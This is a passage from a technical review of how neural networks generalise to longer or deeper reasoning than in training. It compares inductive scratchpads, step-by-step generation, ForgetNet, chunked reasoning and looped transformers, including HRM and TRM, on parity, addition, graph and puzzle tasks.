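`a>x; n>y; q>a; t>n; y>t; x>q; a?t`

The query starts at a, so the first state is `a`. Given the question and `a`, the model finds the entry that begins with a and writes `x`. Given the question and `x`, it writes `q`. The arrow out of q leads to a, where the query started, so the model writes `a;0` and the end token. If that arrow had led to t, it would have written `t;1` and stopped. Each transition takes one lookup and one comparison with the two nodes in the query, and a longer cycle only adds more transitions.

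After training on 6-step walks, a model with the inductive scratchpad could solve the 12-step problems, while one with the ordinary scratchpad could not. But the inductive scratchpad also renumbers positions, so the comparison changes two things at once. These networks learn a separate encoding for each absolute position, and a 12-step walk reaches output positions that no 6-step walk does. The ordinary scratchpad may have failed because those positions were unfamiliar, because the model had learned to stop after six steps, or both. Abbe and colleagues count the renumbering as an advantage of the method. They also argue that encodings based on relative distance wouldn't fully replace it, since the distance from the current state back to the question grows with every step.

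### Parity and addition

For parity, Abbe and colleagues scatter the bits at random over a fixed number of slots. In their 12-slot example, the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 sit in the string `_01_10_0__1_`. Each state records the slot of the current bit (counting from zero), the bit itself, and the parity of the bits so far, where 1 means an odd number of 1s:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
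| Slot | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 (end) |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Parity so far | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To get from the third state to the fourth, the model finds the next occupied slot after slot 4, reads a 0 there, and leaves the parity unchanged. To get to the sixth state, it finds slot 10, reads a 1, and flips the parity. After the last bit, it writes the final parity, 1, and stops.

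They tried two formats for addition. One scatters the digits among random spaces, as in the parity task, and each state holds a pointer to the current digit of each number, the carry, and the answer so far. The other rotates the numbers instead of using pointers. To add 46 and 98, the question might be `fs$46+ih$98=`, where the letters are random filler. The model adds the last digits, 6 and 8, writes 4 and carries 1. It then rotates each number one place to the right, giving `6fs$4` and `8ih$9`, so the next digits to add are at the end. It adds 4, 9 and the carry, writes another 4 and carries 1. After the next rotation, both numbers end in a dollar sign, which means there are no digits left, so the model writes the carry and gets 144.

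| Task | Trained on up to | Worked up to | Input format required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits | Bits scattered over 60 slots |
| Addition with pointers | 10 digits | 18 digits | Digits scattered among random spaces |
| Addition by rotation | 4 digits | 26 digits | A marker and random filler before each number |

Abbe and colleagues ran each experiment with 10 random seeds and report medians. The parity range depends on the seed, and some runs of the rotation method reached 30 digits. Results also depended on the settings for dropout and weight decay, two methods for reducing overfitting.

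The results depend heavily on the formats, which keep the question the same length however many bits or digits it contains, so the tests add steps without lengthening the input. The researchers say they couldn't avoid fixing the question length with absolute positional encodings.

The format also leaves some differences between training and test problems. Repeating one step lets a model handle an unfamiliar number of steps, but the function g still takes the whole question as input, and that question can be unfamiliar too. A question with 55 bits in 60 slots has 5 gaps, while every training question had at least 30. A network that had learned g exactly would reach 60 bits, so this one may fail in the fifties because the questions look unfamiliar.

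It's hard to credit the gain on parity to the blocked history. Abbe and colleagues note that Hattie Zhou and colleagues had already extended a model from 30 bits to 50 with an ordinary scratchpad, by placing a label before each bit so that the model could match its working to the input. The addition results more strongly suggest that blocking the history helps, because models using an earlier scratchpad with a similar recursive layout, but with the older states still visible, went from 10 digits only to 12 or 13. Model sizes and data differ between these experiments, so neither comparison is exact.

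### One step at a time, with the history kept

In *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2023) tested single-step generation on its own. Their problems are lists of equations, such as D=A+2, A=1, B=A+1, C=3+B, followed by a request for the value of C. This example has a depth of 3 because finding C takes three of the equations, and the equation for D is a distraction. They trained T5-base, a small pre-trained transformer, on depths 1 to 5 and tested it on depths up to 12.

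In the all-at-once version, the model wrote the whole chain and the answer without restarting. In the step-by-step version, it wrote one calculation, the program appended that calculation to the input, and the model started again from the longer input. A third version restarted the model after every token. The step-by-step version was the most accurate and the all-at-once version the least. On depth-12 problems the all-at-once models wrote chains that were too short, which is consistent with their having learned how long a chain should be. The third version restarted more often than the step-by-step version but was less accurate, so frequent restarts alone are not enough.

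The choice of steps also mattered. With step-by-step generation, the model got this share of answers right:

| Depth | Shortest path | Backward | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 77.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

On the shortest path, the model writes only the equations it needs, starting from a known value. Before writing A=1, it must already have worked out that C depends on B and B on A. This hidden search gets longer as the problem gets deeper, so the "single step" takes more work in deeper problems. In backward chaining, the model writes out the search, from C to B to A, before filling in the numbers. In exhaustive chaining, it avoids the search by solving every equation it can, including useless ones. Both methods take more steps than the shortest path, but each step is easier. Neither method helped when the model generated everything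 at once.

These models kept their entire history and still got at least 98% of depth-12 problems right with two of the three strategies. So a model doesn't need to forget its history to extrapolate modestly, at least when the training data mix several depths and each call produces one small step. But beyond depth 13, the growing history made the input too long for the model's 512-token limit.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) had used a similar loop for the RuleTaker problems. Suppose Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are big and young are quiet. The model reads these sentences and writes one new fact that follows from a single rule, that Charlie is kind. The program adds this to the facts. The model can then infer that Charlie is young on the second pass and that Charlie is quiet on the third. When nothing new follows,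 the model writes "None" and the loop ends. The program then checks whether the queried statement or its negation is among the results.

A theory that implies three new facts provides four training examples, one for each fact and one for "None". If one fact depends on another, the researchers include the other in the input, so every example needs exactly one rule.

When the training and test problems both went up to five steps, this loop scored almost the same as a version that wrote the whole proof at once. The all-at-once version got at least 98.5% of answers right at every depth, but its share of fully correct proofs fell from 98.7% at one step to 86.4% at five. It wrote its answer before its proof, so the proof can't have helped it find the answer. In the loop, the model builds each later conclusion on facts it has already inferred. Tafjord and colleagues report that the loop's advantage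 over earlier proof-writing methods extends to proofs deeper than any in training.

ProofWriter is Markovian only in a loose sense. Its state contains every fact proved so far, and the loop derives everything that follows from the theory, whether or not it is needed to answer the question.

### Removing the history

The cleanest test of forgetting comes from networks that aren't transformers. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, worked with graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. Their benchmark, CLRS-30, trains networks to imitate 30 textbook algorithms step by step and tests them on inputs much larger than those in training. At each step, the usual network computes

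h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1))

where x(t) encodes the algorithm's current state and h(t−1) holds the network's own hidden vectors from the previous step. A decoder then turns h(t) into a prediction of the next state. Bohde and colleagues deleted h(t−1) and changed nothing else. They call the result ForgetNet.

ForgetNet did better on 23 of the 30 algorithms, averaged over 10 runs each. The gain was 66.79 percentage points for depth-first search, 24.57 for insertion sort and 13.19 for bubble sort. In insertion sort, for example, the state includes the current order of the list, the element most recently inserted and the position reached, which determine the next move. The vectors from earlier steps add no information necessary for choosing that move, but the network can still learn to rely on patterns in them that change on larger inputs.

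ForgetNet did worse on several algorithms, including Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. The network trains on its own predicted states, which are often wrong early in training, so each later step learns from a worse starting point. The old vectors had given the training signal another route back through the steps. Bohde and colleagues therefore added a gate that lets some history through, with a penalty that pushes the gate towards closing. They report that this version also generalises better than existing methods, so history can help during training even if the network should later carry out the step without it.

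The result depends on the benchmark supplying the complete state of the algorithm at every step. If a state left something out, the vectors from earlier steps might be the only place to find it. The larger inputs also contain more data as well as requiring more steps, so the gains aren't purely due to handling more steps.

### When every step follows the same rule

A theory from 2026 explains why some tasks gain more from written steps than others. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, consider a model that gets n examples of a T-step process in its prompt and has to predict where a new case will end up. The process is random, and the right answer is the most likely one. The model simply counts which state most often follows which. If the examples show only the start and the end, the number it needs grows in proportion to

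log(k/δ) / (μ · Δ_end²)

where k is the number of possible states, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, μ is the frequency of the rarest starting state, and Δ_end is the gap in probability between the likeliest final state and its closest rival. If the examples show every step, and every step follows the same rule, the main term becomes

log(k/δ) / (T · π · Δ_step²)

where π is the long-run frequency of the rarest state and Δ_step is the gap for one step.

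T is in the denominator because a 12-step example contains 12 observations of the same rule. When each step has its own rule, T is no longer in the denominator and log(k/δ) becomes log(Tk/δ), so the saving is no longer guaranteed.

The change from Δ_end to Δ_step can matter even more. Suppose a process has two states, and the usual next state follows 90% of the time. The gap is 0.8 for one step but 0.8¹², or about 0.07, after 12 steps. Because the gap is squared, this shrinkage alone raises the number of examples needed by a factor of more than 100.

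Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a language model between 8 and 60 examples of a two-step process, such as one that usually adds 1 and sometimes subtracts 2. Showing the result of the first step helped more when both steps followed the same rule. It also helped more when the steps were noisier. A shared rule had the same effect in modular addition and in questions about the largest cities in the largest US states, where sharing a rule meant ranking both cities and states by population or both by area.

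This theory concerns how many examples a model needs at a fixed number of steps, and the experiments used at most two steps. It doesn't predict whether a model trained on 6 steps will manage 12. It helps explain why the cycle task and parity suit the method so well. Every step in them is the same operation, so each training problem provides many examples of it, whereas a proof that applies a different theorem on each line provides only one example of each.

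### Chunked reasoning in language models

Nobody can write out the correct states for a hard competition problem in advance, so we can't apply the inductive scratchpad to one directly. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) lets the model develop its own states. Its method, Delethink, divides a long chain of thought into chunks. The model reasons as usual for up to 8,000 tokens. Delethink then clears the context and restarts the model with the question, the first hundred or so tokens of its reasoning (which may contain a plan), and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the cycle repeats. Five chunks allow up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

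The researchers trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, in this way on about 40,000 math problems, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A model that fails to write down what it needs before a reset will tend to lose the reward, even though the reward doesn't specify what to carry over.

On competition mathematics, the chunked model matched or beat one trained with ordinary long reasoning and the same 24,000-token allowance. The difference was larger when both models reasoned for longer than in training. The ordinary model's accuracy stopped rising near its training limit, while the chunked model's kept rising up to 128,000 tokens. The chunked model needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some problems.

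Attention work also grows more slowly when the model reasons in chunks: doubling the length of the reasoning only doubles the work, whereas with ordinary attention it roughly quadruples. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to reason for about 96,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 graphics processor the ordinary way, and 7 months in chunks.

Part of the advantage probably comes from keeping the context at a familiar size. Past 24,000 tokens, the ordinary model's context is longer than any it had during reinforcement learning. The chunked model's context never grows much beyond 8,000 tokens, however long it runs. Renumbering the positions has the same effect in the inductive scratchpad.

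Some of the gain may also come from stopping later. Even before training in chunks, R1-Distill kept improving for longer with chunked reasoning than with ordinary reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model has no information about how much it has already written, so it is less likely to stop. Stopping later would be useful, but it isn't the same as learning a better step.

The number of tokens also doesn't measure the number of reasoning steps, since a model can use 100,000 tokens trying one approach after another. The researchers didn't choose test problems that need longer chains of inference than the training problems. The experiment shows that a model can make good use of far more computation than it had in training, but it doesn't directly test depth extrapolation.

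### Tasks without a compact state

The cycle task has an unusually small state. Every node has one arrow out, so the model needs to remember only the current node. If nodes had several arrows out, a search would also need a record of untried branches, and that record could grow with the graph. An inductive scratchpad can hold a list or a table as its state, but the model then has to copy most of it at every step.

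Copying is a source of error. Aoki and colleagues examined 32 wrong answers to depth-12 problems with shortest-path chaining, and 53% of them involved miscopying an equation from the question. At each step, a model has 100 times as many chances to miscopy something with a 100-token state as with a one-token state.

Delethink avoids recopying everything by carrying over a large block of text. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that 8,000 tokens fill about 20 textbook pages, so the model carries around ten pages of its own notes into each new chunk. Smaller blocks work less well. With the total allowance held at about 24,000 tokens, chunks of 4,000 did slightly worse than chunks of 8,000, and chunks of 2,000 did clearly worse, though still better than the untrained model.

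The researchers chose crosswords as a task that might break the method, because a solver has to keep track of every word already in the grid. They tested two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, without training them to reason in chunks. The models did about as well as with ordinary reasoning on 7×7 puzzles but worse on 14×14 puzzles, although they still solved some. Training might teach them to restate the grid before each reset, but they will lose some of the information they need if it exceeds 4,000 tokens.

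### Who designs the state

In most of the controlled experiments, the researchers already knew the algorithm. Abbe and colleagues decided that a parity state should contain a slot, a bit and a running total. Tafjord and colleagues used known proofs to put the facts in a valid order. CLRS-30 records the intermediate states of textbook algorithms. Someone who can specify the states this completely can usually write a short program that solves the task perfectly. These experiments therefore show that a network can learn to repeat a step it has been shown, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find the step itself.

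Abbe and colleagues accept the point. They suggest that learning such tasks may still give a model useful habits, and that a model trained on many of them might apply the inductive format to new ones. They leave this for later work. Their theorem on unguided scratchpads also suggests that a network trained from scratch would have trouble finding useful states by itself.

Delethink is the best evidence that a model can work out its own states, although it starts from a pre-trained model that already writes out intermediate results. The program also always keeps the last 4,000 tokens, so the model doesn't choose what to keep and has to make sure those tokens contain what it needs.

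### Errors that the next step cannot see

A Markovian model can't compare its current state with earlier ones, so it can't detect a wrong state that looks normal. In the six-node example, suppose the model is at x and writes y instead of q. The next lookup, from y to t, is correct. Since t is the target, the model stops and answers 1, although no path exists.

The same happens in parity, where a wrong running total looks exactly like a right one. In ProofWriter, a false conclusion is added to the list of facts, and later steps use it like any other fact.

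If a model keeps its earlier steps in context, it may detect a contradiction between them. But a single-step format makes outside checking easier, because testing a transition requires only the question and two neighbouring states. Voting on each step can reduce errors enough to complete very long chains, such as a Tower of Hanoi solution of more than a million moves.

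## The view that a network should loop over its hidden state

Training a model with the inductive scratchpad requires deciding in advance what each state should contain. A looped network avoids this because training determines what its hidden vectors store between loops. On this view, a network that learns a reusable step can solve longer problems by running more loops.

### Two versions of the loop

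In the basic update, h(r+1) = f(h(r)), the question enters only once, in h(0), so the block has to preserve whatever later loops will need. A common variant adds the question's embedded tokens, x, back in at every loop:

h(r+1) = f(h(r) + x)

Researchers call this input injection. Like the inductive scratchpad, it keeps the question available at every step. Neither formula includes the loop number or any state before the current one, so both processes are Markovian. But the hidden state has a vector for every token, so it has room to store some history.

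Sharing weights also helps a network use facts it has memorised, as opposed to facts given in the question. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", an ordinary transformer retrieves John Lennon in its early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones. Kohli and colleagues explain that if training has stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the early layers, the later layers can't use it. A looped network runs the layers that store the fact again in the next loop, so it can use any fact or rule at any depth.

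### More loops for longer strings and larger mazes

Much of this work goes back to *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), which compared networks that reuse one four-layer block with ordinary networks of the same depth. Both kinds were convolutional networks (each position combines information from its neighbours) rather than transformers.

One task was to compute the parity of a string of bits up to each position, so 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. The networks trained on 32-bit strings. On 40-bit strings, the looped networks scored between 25% and 35% with the 9 to 11 loops they had used in training, and ordinary networks of the same depth scored between 22% and 25%, so sharing weights alone made only a modest difference. With extra loops, the looped networks got over 90% of longer strings right. The ordinary networks never scored above 53% on 40-bit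 strings, even with up to 528 layers.

The researchers also read out the network's answer after every loop. The network settled the early bits first and then worked along the string, much as a person keeping a running total would.

In the second task, the networks trained on 9×9 mazes and had to mark the shortest path through 13×13 ones. Networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 loops and over 70% when run for 25. In the third task, the networks trained on chess puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385 and had to find the best move in harder ones. Extra loops helped only slightly, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a puzzle's rating may not measure how much computation it needs.

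The longer strings and larger mazes also contain more input, so these tests don't isolate the number of steps. The researchers kept only the parity networks that reached 100% accuracy in training. For each problem, they used the answer from the loop at which the network was most confident. The choice of loop can matter, since in one maze the output was right for two loops and then a few squares flipped.

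### Training with a known number of loops

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, applied the idea to transformers and also gave the model, during training, the number of steps each problem needs.

Fan and colleagues started from RASP-L, a small programming language. A fixed-depth transformer can run RASP-L programs and can usually learn them in a way that works at any length. RASP-L doesn't allow loops, and nobody knows a RASP-L program that solves parity or addition by writing the answer one token at a time. They therefore considered tasks that can be solved by repeating one RASP-L program T(n) times, where n is the length of the problem. For parity, T(n) = n, because each repetition combines one more bit with the running answer.

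Binary addition takes T(n) = n + 1 repetitions. Each repetition adds the two numbers without carrying and saves the carries for the next one. For 11 + 01, the first repetition gives 10 with 10 to carry, the second gives 00 with 100 to carry, and the third gives the answer, 100.

In training, the model runs exactly T(n) loops, and the loss covers only the final answer. For parity, the loss applies after seven loops on a 7-bit problem and after eight on an 8-bit problem. Because both problems use the same block, Fan and colleagues expect it to learn a step that works at any point in the computation, even though it isn't trained on the intermediate results.

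The looped model, trained on parity problems of up to 20 bits, was nearly perfect on problems of more than 40 bits. On addition and copying, ordinary transformers failed when problems were 10 digits longer than the longest in training, while the looped model was still almost perfect. A transformer that always looped 20 times did better than ordinary ones on some tasks, but not as well as the model whose loop count matched the problem. Re-adding the input generally helped too, most clearly on addition, counting the 1s in a string, and listing a string's distinct symbols.

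None of these models used positional encodings, so unfamiliar position numbers can't explain why the ordinary models failed. But the looped model had two other advantages. It produced the whole answer at once instead of token by token, and its training data included the right number of loops, which requires knowing roughly what algorithm solves the task.

The model depends less on this information at inference. The researchers ran many loops and chose the loop count at which the model was most confident across a set of equally long problems. Accuracy was then close to 100% on the lengths they plotted. Choosing a loop count separately for each problem worked almost as well on addition, copying, multiplication and listing distinct symbols, where the model keeps its answer once it has found it. It worked less well on the other tasks, where further loops can change the answer again.

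### Combining facts that training never combined

Kohli and colleagues removed this information from training as well. Their test uses invented facts. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain without writing out intermediate steps.

The first experiment used 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, and 5% of the facts were left out of the two-step training questions. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely on two-step questions built from those held-out facts. So did an eight-layer one, however long it trained. A four-layer model looped twice does as much computation as the eight-layer one, but it learned to answer the questions after about 7,000 passes through the data. With four loops, it needed about 2,000.

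To see why, the researchers decoded the hidden vectors after each layer as if they were the model's final output. On the held-out facts, the eight-layer transformer found the intermediate entity only from about the seventh layer, which left too few layers to look up the second fact. Training had also never required its later layers to store facts that didn't appear in two-step questions. In the looped model, the second loop could look up the second fact in the same layers that had supplied the first.

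The looped model first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer questions that combined the same facts in new ways, and only much later learned to use the held-out facts.

### From 12 steps to 19

Kohli and colleagues built longer chains from 200 entities and 10 relations. In an earlier version of this dataset, models trained on up to 40 steps seemed to solve 80-step questions, but swapping hidden vectors between two 60-step questions showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. If a relation can lead from several entities to the same one, different chains merge, and after enough steps the starting entity hardly affects the answer.

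They fixed this by making every relation a permutation, so that no relation maps two entities to the same one. Two chains with the same relations but different starting points then never merge, so the model can't ignore the earlier part of the question.

Training followed a curriculum that began with single facts and two-step questions, and added three-step questions once the model got 95% of held-out two-step questions right. The same threshold applied at each later stage, and training stopped when a model could no longer reach it. The start was by far the slowest part. One model needed over 1.3 million training updates to master four steps, but very few more to go from four steps to 19.

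The block had four layers. Some models used the same number of loops throughout training. Others used a random number for each batch, between 2 and 8 and averaging about 4. Because the curriculum let better models train on harder questions, the researchers also compared models that all trained on questions of up to 12 steps:

| Loops in training | Longest chains solved with extra loops |
|---|---|
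| Always 6 | 14 steps |
| Always 8 | 19 steps |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 19 steps |

All the models had difficulty beyond their training range when they ran no more loops than in training, so the gain comes from extra computation at inference. Random loop counts helped in a different way, by letting the model learn longer training questions under the full curriculum, which allowed it to go further at inference. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops.

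Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer training questions than a 4-layer one, but none could solve questions longer than those it had trained on. This is good evidence that the loop itself helps, not just the depth. Larger blocks and higher maximum loop counts didn't consistently increase the ratio of the longest chain a model could solve to the longest it had trained on.

The results depended heavily on the initial weights. The models above started with weights that made the block do nothing, so that many loops were no less stable than one. With the usual random weights, five runs of the same five-loop design behaved very differently from one another, and one gained nothing from extra loops.

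### When to stop

A model that doesn't know how many steps a question needs also doesn't know when to stop. Kohli and colleagues stop the loop when both of these conditions hold:

KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) < 0.01 and H(p_t) < 3

Here p_t is the model's probability for each possible answer after loop t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much those probabilities have changed since the previous loop. H is their entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many answers. An existing rule used only the first condition, but it often stopped too early, because the probabilities can stay almost the same for a loop while their entropy is still high. With both conditions, the number of loops followed the number of steps more closely, and accuracy improved.

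Stopping matters because too many loops can undo a right answer, a problem called overthinking. The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct entity and the highest-scoring wrong one. On every model and chain length they plotted, the gap grew to a peak and then shrank with more loops. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the questions that need the most loops are also the most prone to overthinking. The gap shrank more slowly in models trained with random loop counts. Re-adding the input, which had reduced overthinking in earlier networks, didn't solve the problem here.

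### Supervising each loop on what it can compute

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the network much more help in training. Each problem is a list of equations in arithmetic modulo 23, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 22. Some variables have given values, and others depend on earlier variables. The model has to find every value, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

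Suppose a = 20, b = 2, c = 6, d = a + b, e = b + c and f = d × e. In each loop, the intended method works out every value that depends only on values already known. It reads off a, b and c in the first loop, calculates d = 22 and e = 8 in the second, and calculates f in the third, which is 176, or 15 modulo 23.

The researchers combined four mechanisms:

- **Loops that match the problem.** The loop count grows in proportion to the depth of the equations.
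- **Supervision at every loop.** After loop t, the loss covers the variables that t loops are enough to compute, and no others.
- **Discrete states.** After each loop, the network picks the most likely symbol for each feature of each token, such as its value. The next loop starts from fresh vectors for those symbols, so small errors in the old vectors can't accumulate.
- **Error correction.** Training occasionally replaces some of the computed values with wrong ones, and the network has to repair them.

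The supervision adds up this loss over every loop t and every variable i:

1[depth(i) ≤ t] · ℓ(prediction of i after loop t, true value of i)

The first factor is 1 if the variable is within reach after t loops and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. In the example, f adds nothing to the loss until the third loop.

All the models trained on problems with up to 32 variables. Networks without intermediate supervision did badly even within that range. A transformer that wrote out its working was nearly perfect up to 32 variables but began to fail at around 40. Looped networks with intermediate supervision went further, though their accuracy fell gradually as the problems grew. Making the states discrete slowed this decline, and adding error correction kept the model nearly perfect up to 128 variables.

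Altabaa and colleagues traced how this works in a two-layer version of the block. The first layer finds the names of the variables in an equation, the second looks up the values already computed for them in earlier equations, and a feed-forward network does the arithmetic. These steps don't depend on the length of the list, which helps explain why the method works on longer lists.

This model is closer to the inductive scratchpad than to a loop that develops its own hidden state, because the researchers chose the symbols and the order of the calculation, and each loop starts from a state that a person could read. It also avoids one weakness of the scratchpad, which is that a wrong running total in a parity problem looks just like a right one. This model keeps the equations in its state alongside the values, so it can recalculate a value and replace it if it's wrong.

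The researchers report the best model of each type after an extensive search over designs. A problem with four times as many variables doesn't necessarily need four times as many steps, so the jump from 32 to 128 variables may overstate how many extra steps the model took.

### Supervising each loop on the final answer

Chen (2026) found in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* that supervising every loop can also do harm. The main task is to decide whether a path joins two nodes of a graph. The network has one shared layer, and a mask lets each node attend only to its neighbours, so information can cross only one edge per loop. A path of eight edges therefore needs at least eight loops, however the network is trained.

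The network keeps most of its old state at each loop:

h(r+1) = z · g(h(r)) + (1 − z) · h(r)

Here g is the shared layer, and z is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network computes separately for each number in the state. The gate starts at about 0.12, so each loop initially keeps 88% of the previous state. This helps the training signal travel back through many loops. About 13% (0.88¹⁶) passes through 16 loops unchanged, compared with about 0.0015% if the gate started at one half. Without the gate, accuracy on longer paths was slightly lower on average but varied much more between runs.

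A small version trained on paths of up to five edges solved every problem with up to eight edges when it ran at least one loop per edge. With one loop fewer, it did no better than chance. It failed on 10-edge problems regardless of the number of loops, but a wider version could solve them.

Chen then compared three training losses on this wider version. The first covered only the answer after the last loop. The second was the average loss over all loops, with the final answer as the target for each. The third gave this average a weight of 10% and the last loop's loss a weight of 90%.

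| Loss covers | Accuracy on 12-edge paths after one loop | Accuracy on 10-edge paths with enough loops |
|---|---|---|
| The last loop only | 50.0% | 84% |
| Mostly the last loop, with 10% weight on the average | 69.4% | 50% |
| The average over every loop | 65.4% | 51% |

After one loop, information can't have crossed 12 edges, so any accuracy much above 50% in the first column must come from a shortcut. Chen suggests that the network estimates the answer from things like the number of arrows leaving the starting node. The second column shows that even a 10% weight on the early loops reduced accuracy on 10-edge paths to chance. Tripling the network's width raised average accuracy on longer paths from 75% to 87% when the loss was on the last loop only, but left it at about 75% when the loss was on every loop.

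Chen's other two tasks, evaluating nested true-or-false expressions and working out family relations from shuffled sentences, are less favourable to looping. On problems deeper than those in training, an ordinary transformer, which runs each layer once, matched the looped one or beat it by up to two points, although it had four to six times as many parameters. Looping made the network smaller on these tasks but didn't help it solve deeper problems than the ordinary transformer could. Looping also uses less memory than writing out steps, because its memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops.

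### Whether to supervise the hidden steps

Altabaa and colleagues and Chen both supervise every loop, yet their results appear to conflict. Altabaa and colleagues' model handles problems four times as large as those in training, while Chen's loses the ability to solve 10-edge problems. The reason is probably that the training targets differ. Altabaa and colleagues train each loop only on values that it can already compute. Chen trains the network to give the final answer after a single loop, when it can often do no better than guess, so training rewards good guesses. This guessing then seems to displace the slower method that works on longer paths.

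The experiment by Kohli and colleagues, which used random loop counts, suggests that requiring an answer after too few loops does harm only if there is a shortcut. Their model sometimes had to answer a 12-step question after two loops, which was probably too few, yet this didn't hurt it. In their task, every relation is a permutation, so following only some of the relations gives almost no information about where the chain ends. In Chen's graphs, however, the number of arrows at a node gives some information about the answer.

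Supervising hidden steps is probably safe if each loop only has to produce a result it can compute by that point. It's less clear how much this supervision helps. In the ablation by Altabaa and colleagues, the looped model that lacked supervision also lacked a flexible loop count, so the improvement might come from either or both. Chen didn't test a loss that trains the model to predict, after loop t, which nodes lie within t edges of the start. That experiment would compare the two kinds of target on the same task.

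Looped networks can extrapolate without supervision of their intermediate results. Fan and colleagues trained theirs on problems with 20 bits and it solved problems with more than 40, and Kohli and colleagues trained theirs on 12 steps and it solved problems with 19. Supervision also requires knowing the right intermediate results, and if researchers have to supply them, looping loses its main advantage over the inductive scratchpad.

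### Small recursive puzzle solvers

The best-known looped models of this kind are small networks that solve puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025, consists of two networks with 27 million parameters in total. The first network updates its state several times, then the second updates its own state once, and the cycle repeats. Its designers compared this to fast and slow processes in the brain.

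Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, offers a simpler explanation. The slow state, y, is the current answer, and the fast state, z, holds the working. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in the same paper uses one two-layer network for both:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

TRM repeats this cycle three times, then compares its answer with the solution. It repeats the whole process up to 16 times for each puzzle. With at most 7 million parameters, TRM solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for HRM, and 85% of a set of 30×30 mazes, compared with 75% for HRM.

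Like Chen's harmful loss, this training repeatedly compares the network's output with the final answer. But TRM does 42 layers of computation before the first comparison. In a Sudoku, the loss also covers each cell separately, so a network can improve its score by filling in the easy cells first, which is progress towards the solution. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation in which repeated supervision raised HRM's accuracy on the foundation's abstract grid puzzles from 19% to 39%.

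None of these scores measures depth extrapolation, because the test puzzles are of the same kind as the training puzzles. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues came closer to measuring it in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (September 2026). They retrained HRM, TRM and a variant called the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) on the same data, and compared them with an unlooped network and their own new looped model.

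One of their tests uses the Game of Life, in which a fixed rule turns each grid of live and dead cells into the next. The model is given a starting grid and a number k, and has to produce the grid after k steps. The OOD tests include new starting grids, and familiar grids taken 1, 2, 3 or 10 steps further than in training. In the arithmetic test, the model is given a calculation with its operators hidden, such as 3, 4 and 5 with a result of 35, and has to find the operators (add 3 and 4, then multiply by 5). The calculations have results up to 101 in training and from 102 to 201 in the OOD test. The OOD calculations aren't longer than the training ones, so only the Game of Life test has problems that need more steps than those in training.

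| Model | Game of Life, ID | Game of Life, OOD | Arithmetic, ID | Arithmetic, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped network | 8.2% | 7.5% | 78.5% | 7.5% |
| HRM | 5.0% | 0.3% | 92.0% | 13.8% |
| TRM | 7.1% | 7.1% | 98.8% | 36.2% |
| URM | 55.4% | 55.3% | 95.6% | 28.5% |
| New model | 66.1% | 65.8% | 96.3% | 71.2% |

HRM and TRM did no better on the Game of Life than the unlooped network, so a loop alone isn't enough to learn the rule. The two models that did learn it scored almost the same on OOD problems as on ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but the OOD score is an average over all the OOD sets, including the one with new grids. The average could hide a small drop at 10 extra steps, though a sharp drop would have to be offset by better scores on other sets. Grids also had different training limits, so a value of k beyond the limit for one grid could have appeared in training with another.

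Shakhvalieva and colleagues also changed one feature at a time. Separate fast and slow networks had no consistent advantage over a single shared one, so HRM's hierarchy isn't necessary. Details of training mattered more. Like TRM, their model sends the training signal back through only the last part of the loop. The model scored 71.2% on the OOD arithmetic problems with one way of choosing that part and 17.9% with another, although both covered the same number of updates and the second had the best ID score, 99.6%. They ran each setting only once. On the Game of Life, measures to stabilise training raised average OOD accuracy by only about two points but reduced the standard deviation between runs from 2.9 points to 0.1.

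Finally, they let the model run for longer than in training. This helped most on arithmetic and Sudoku and had little effect on the Game of Life, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles. But the model already applies its four-layer block 12 times in each of 16 rounds, or 768 layers of computation for every problem. That may be more than enough for 10 extra steps of the Game of Life, in which case the test couldn't show whether extra loops allow extra reasoning steps.

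## The view that better training is enough

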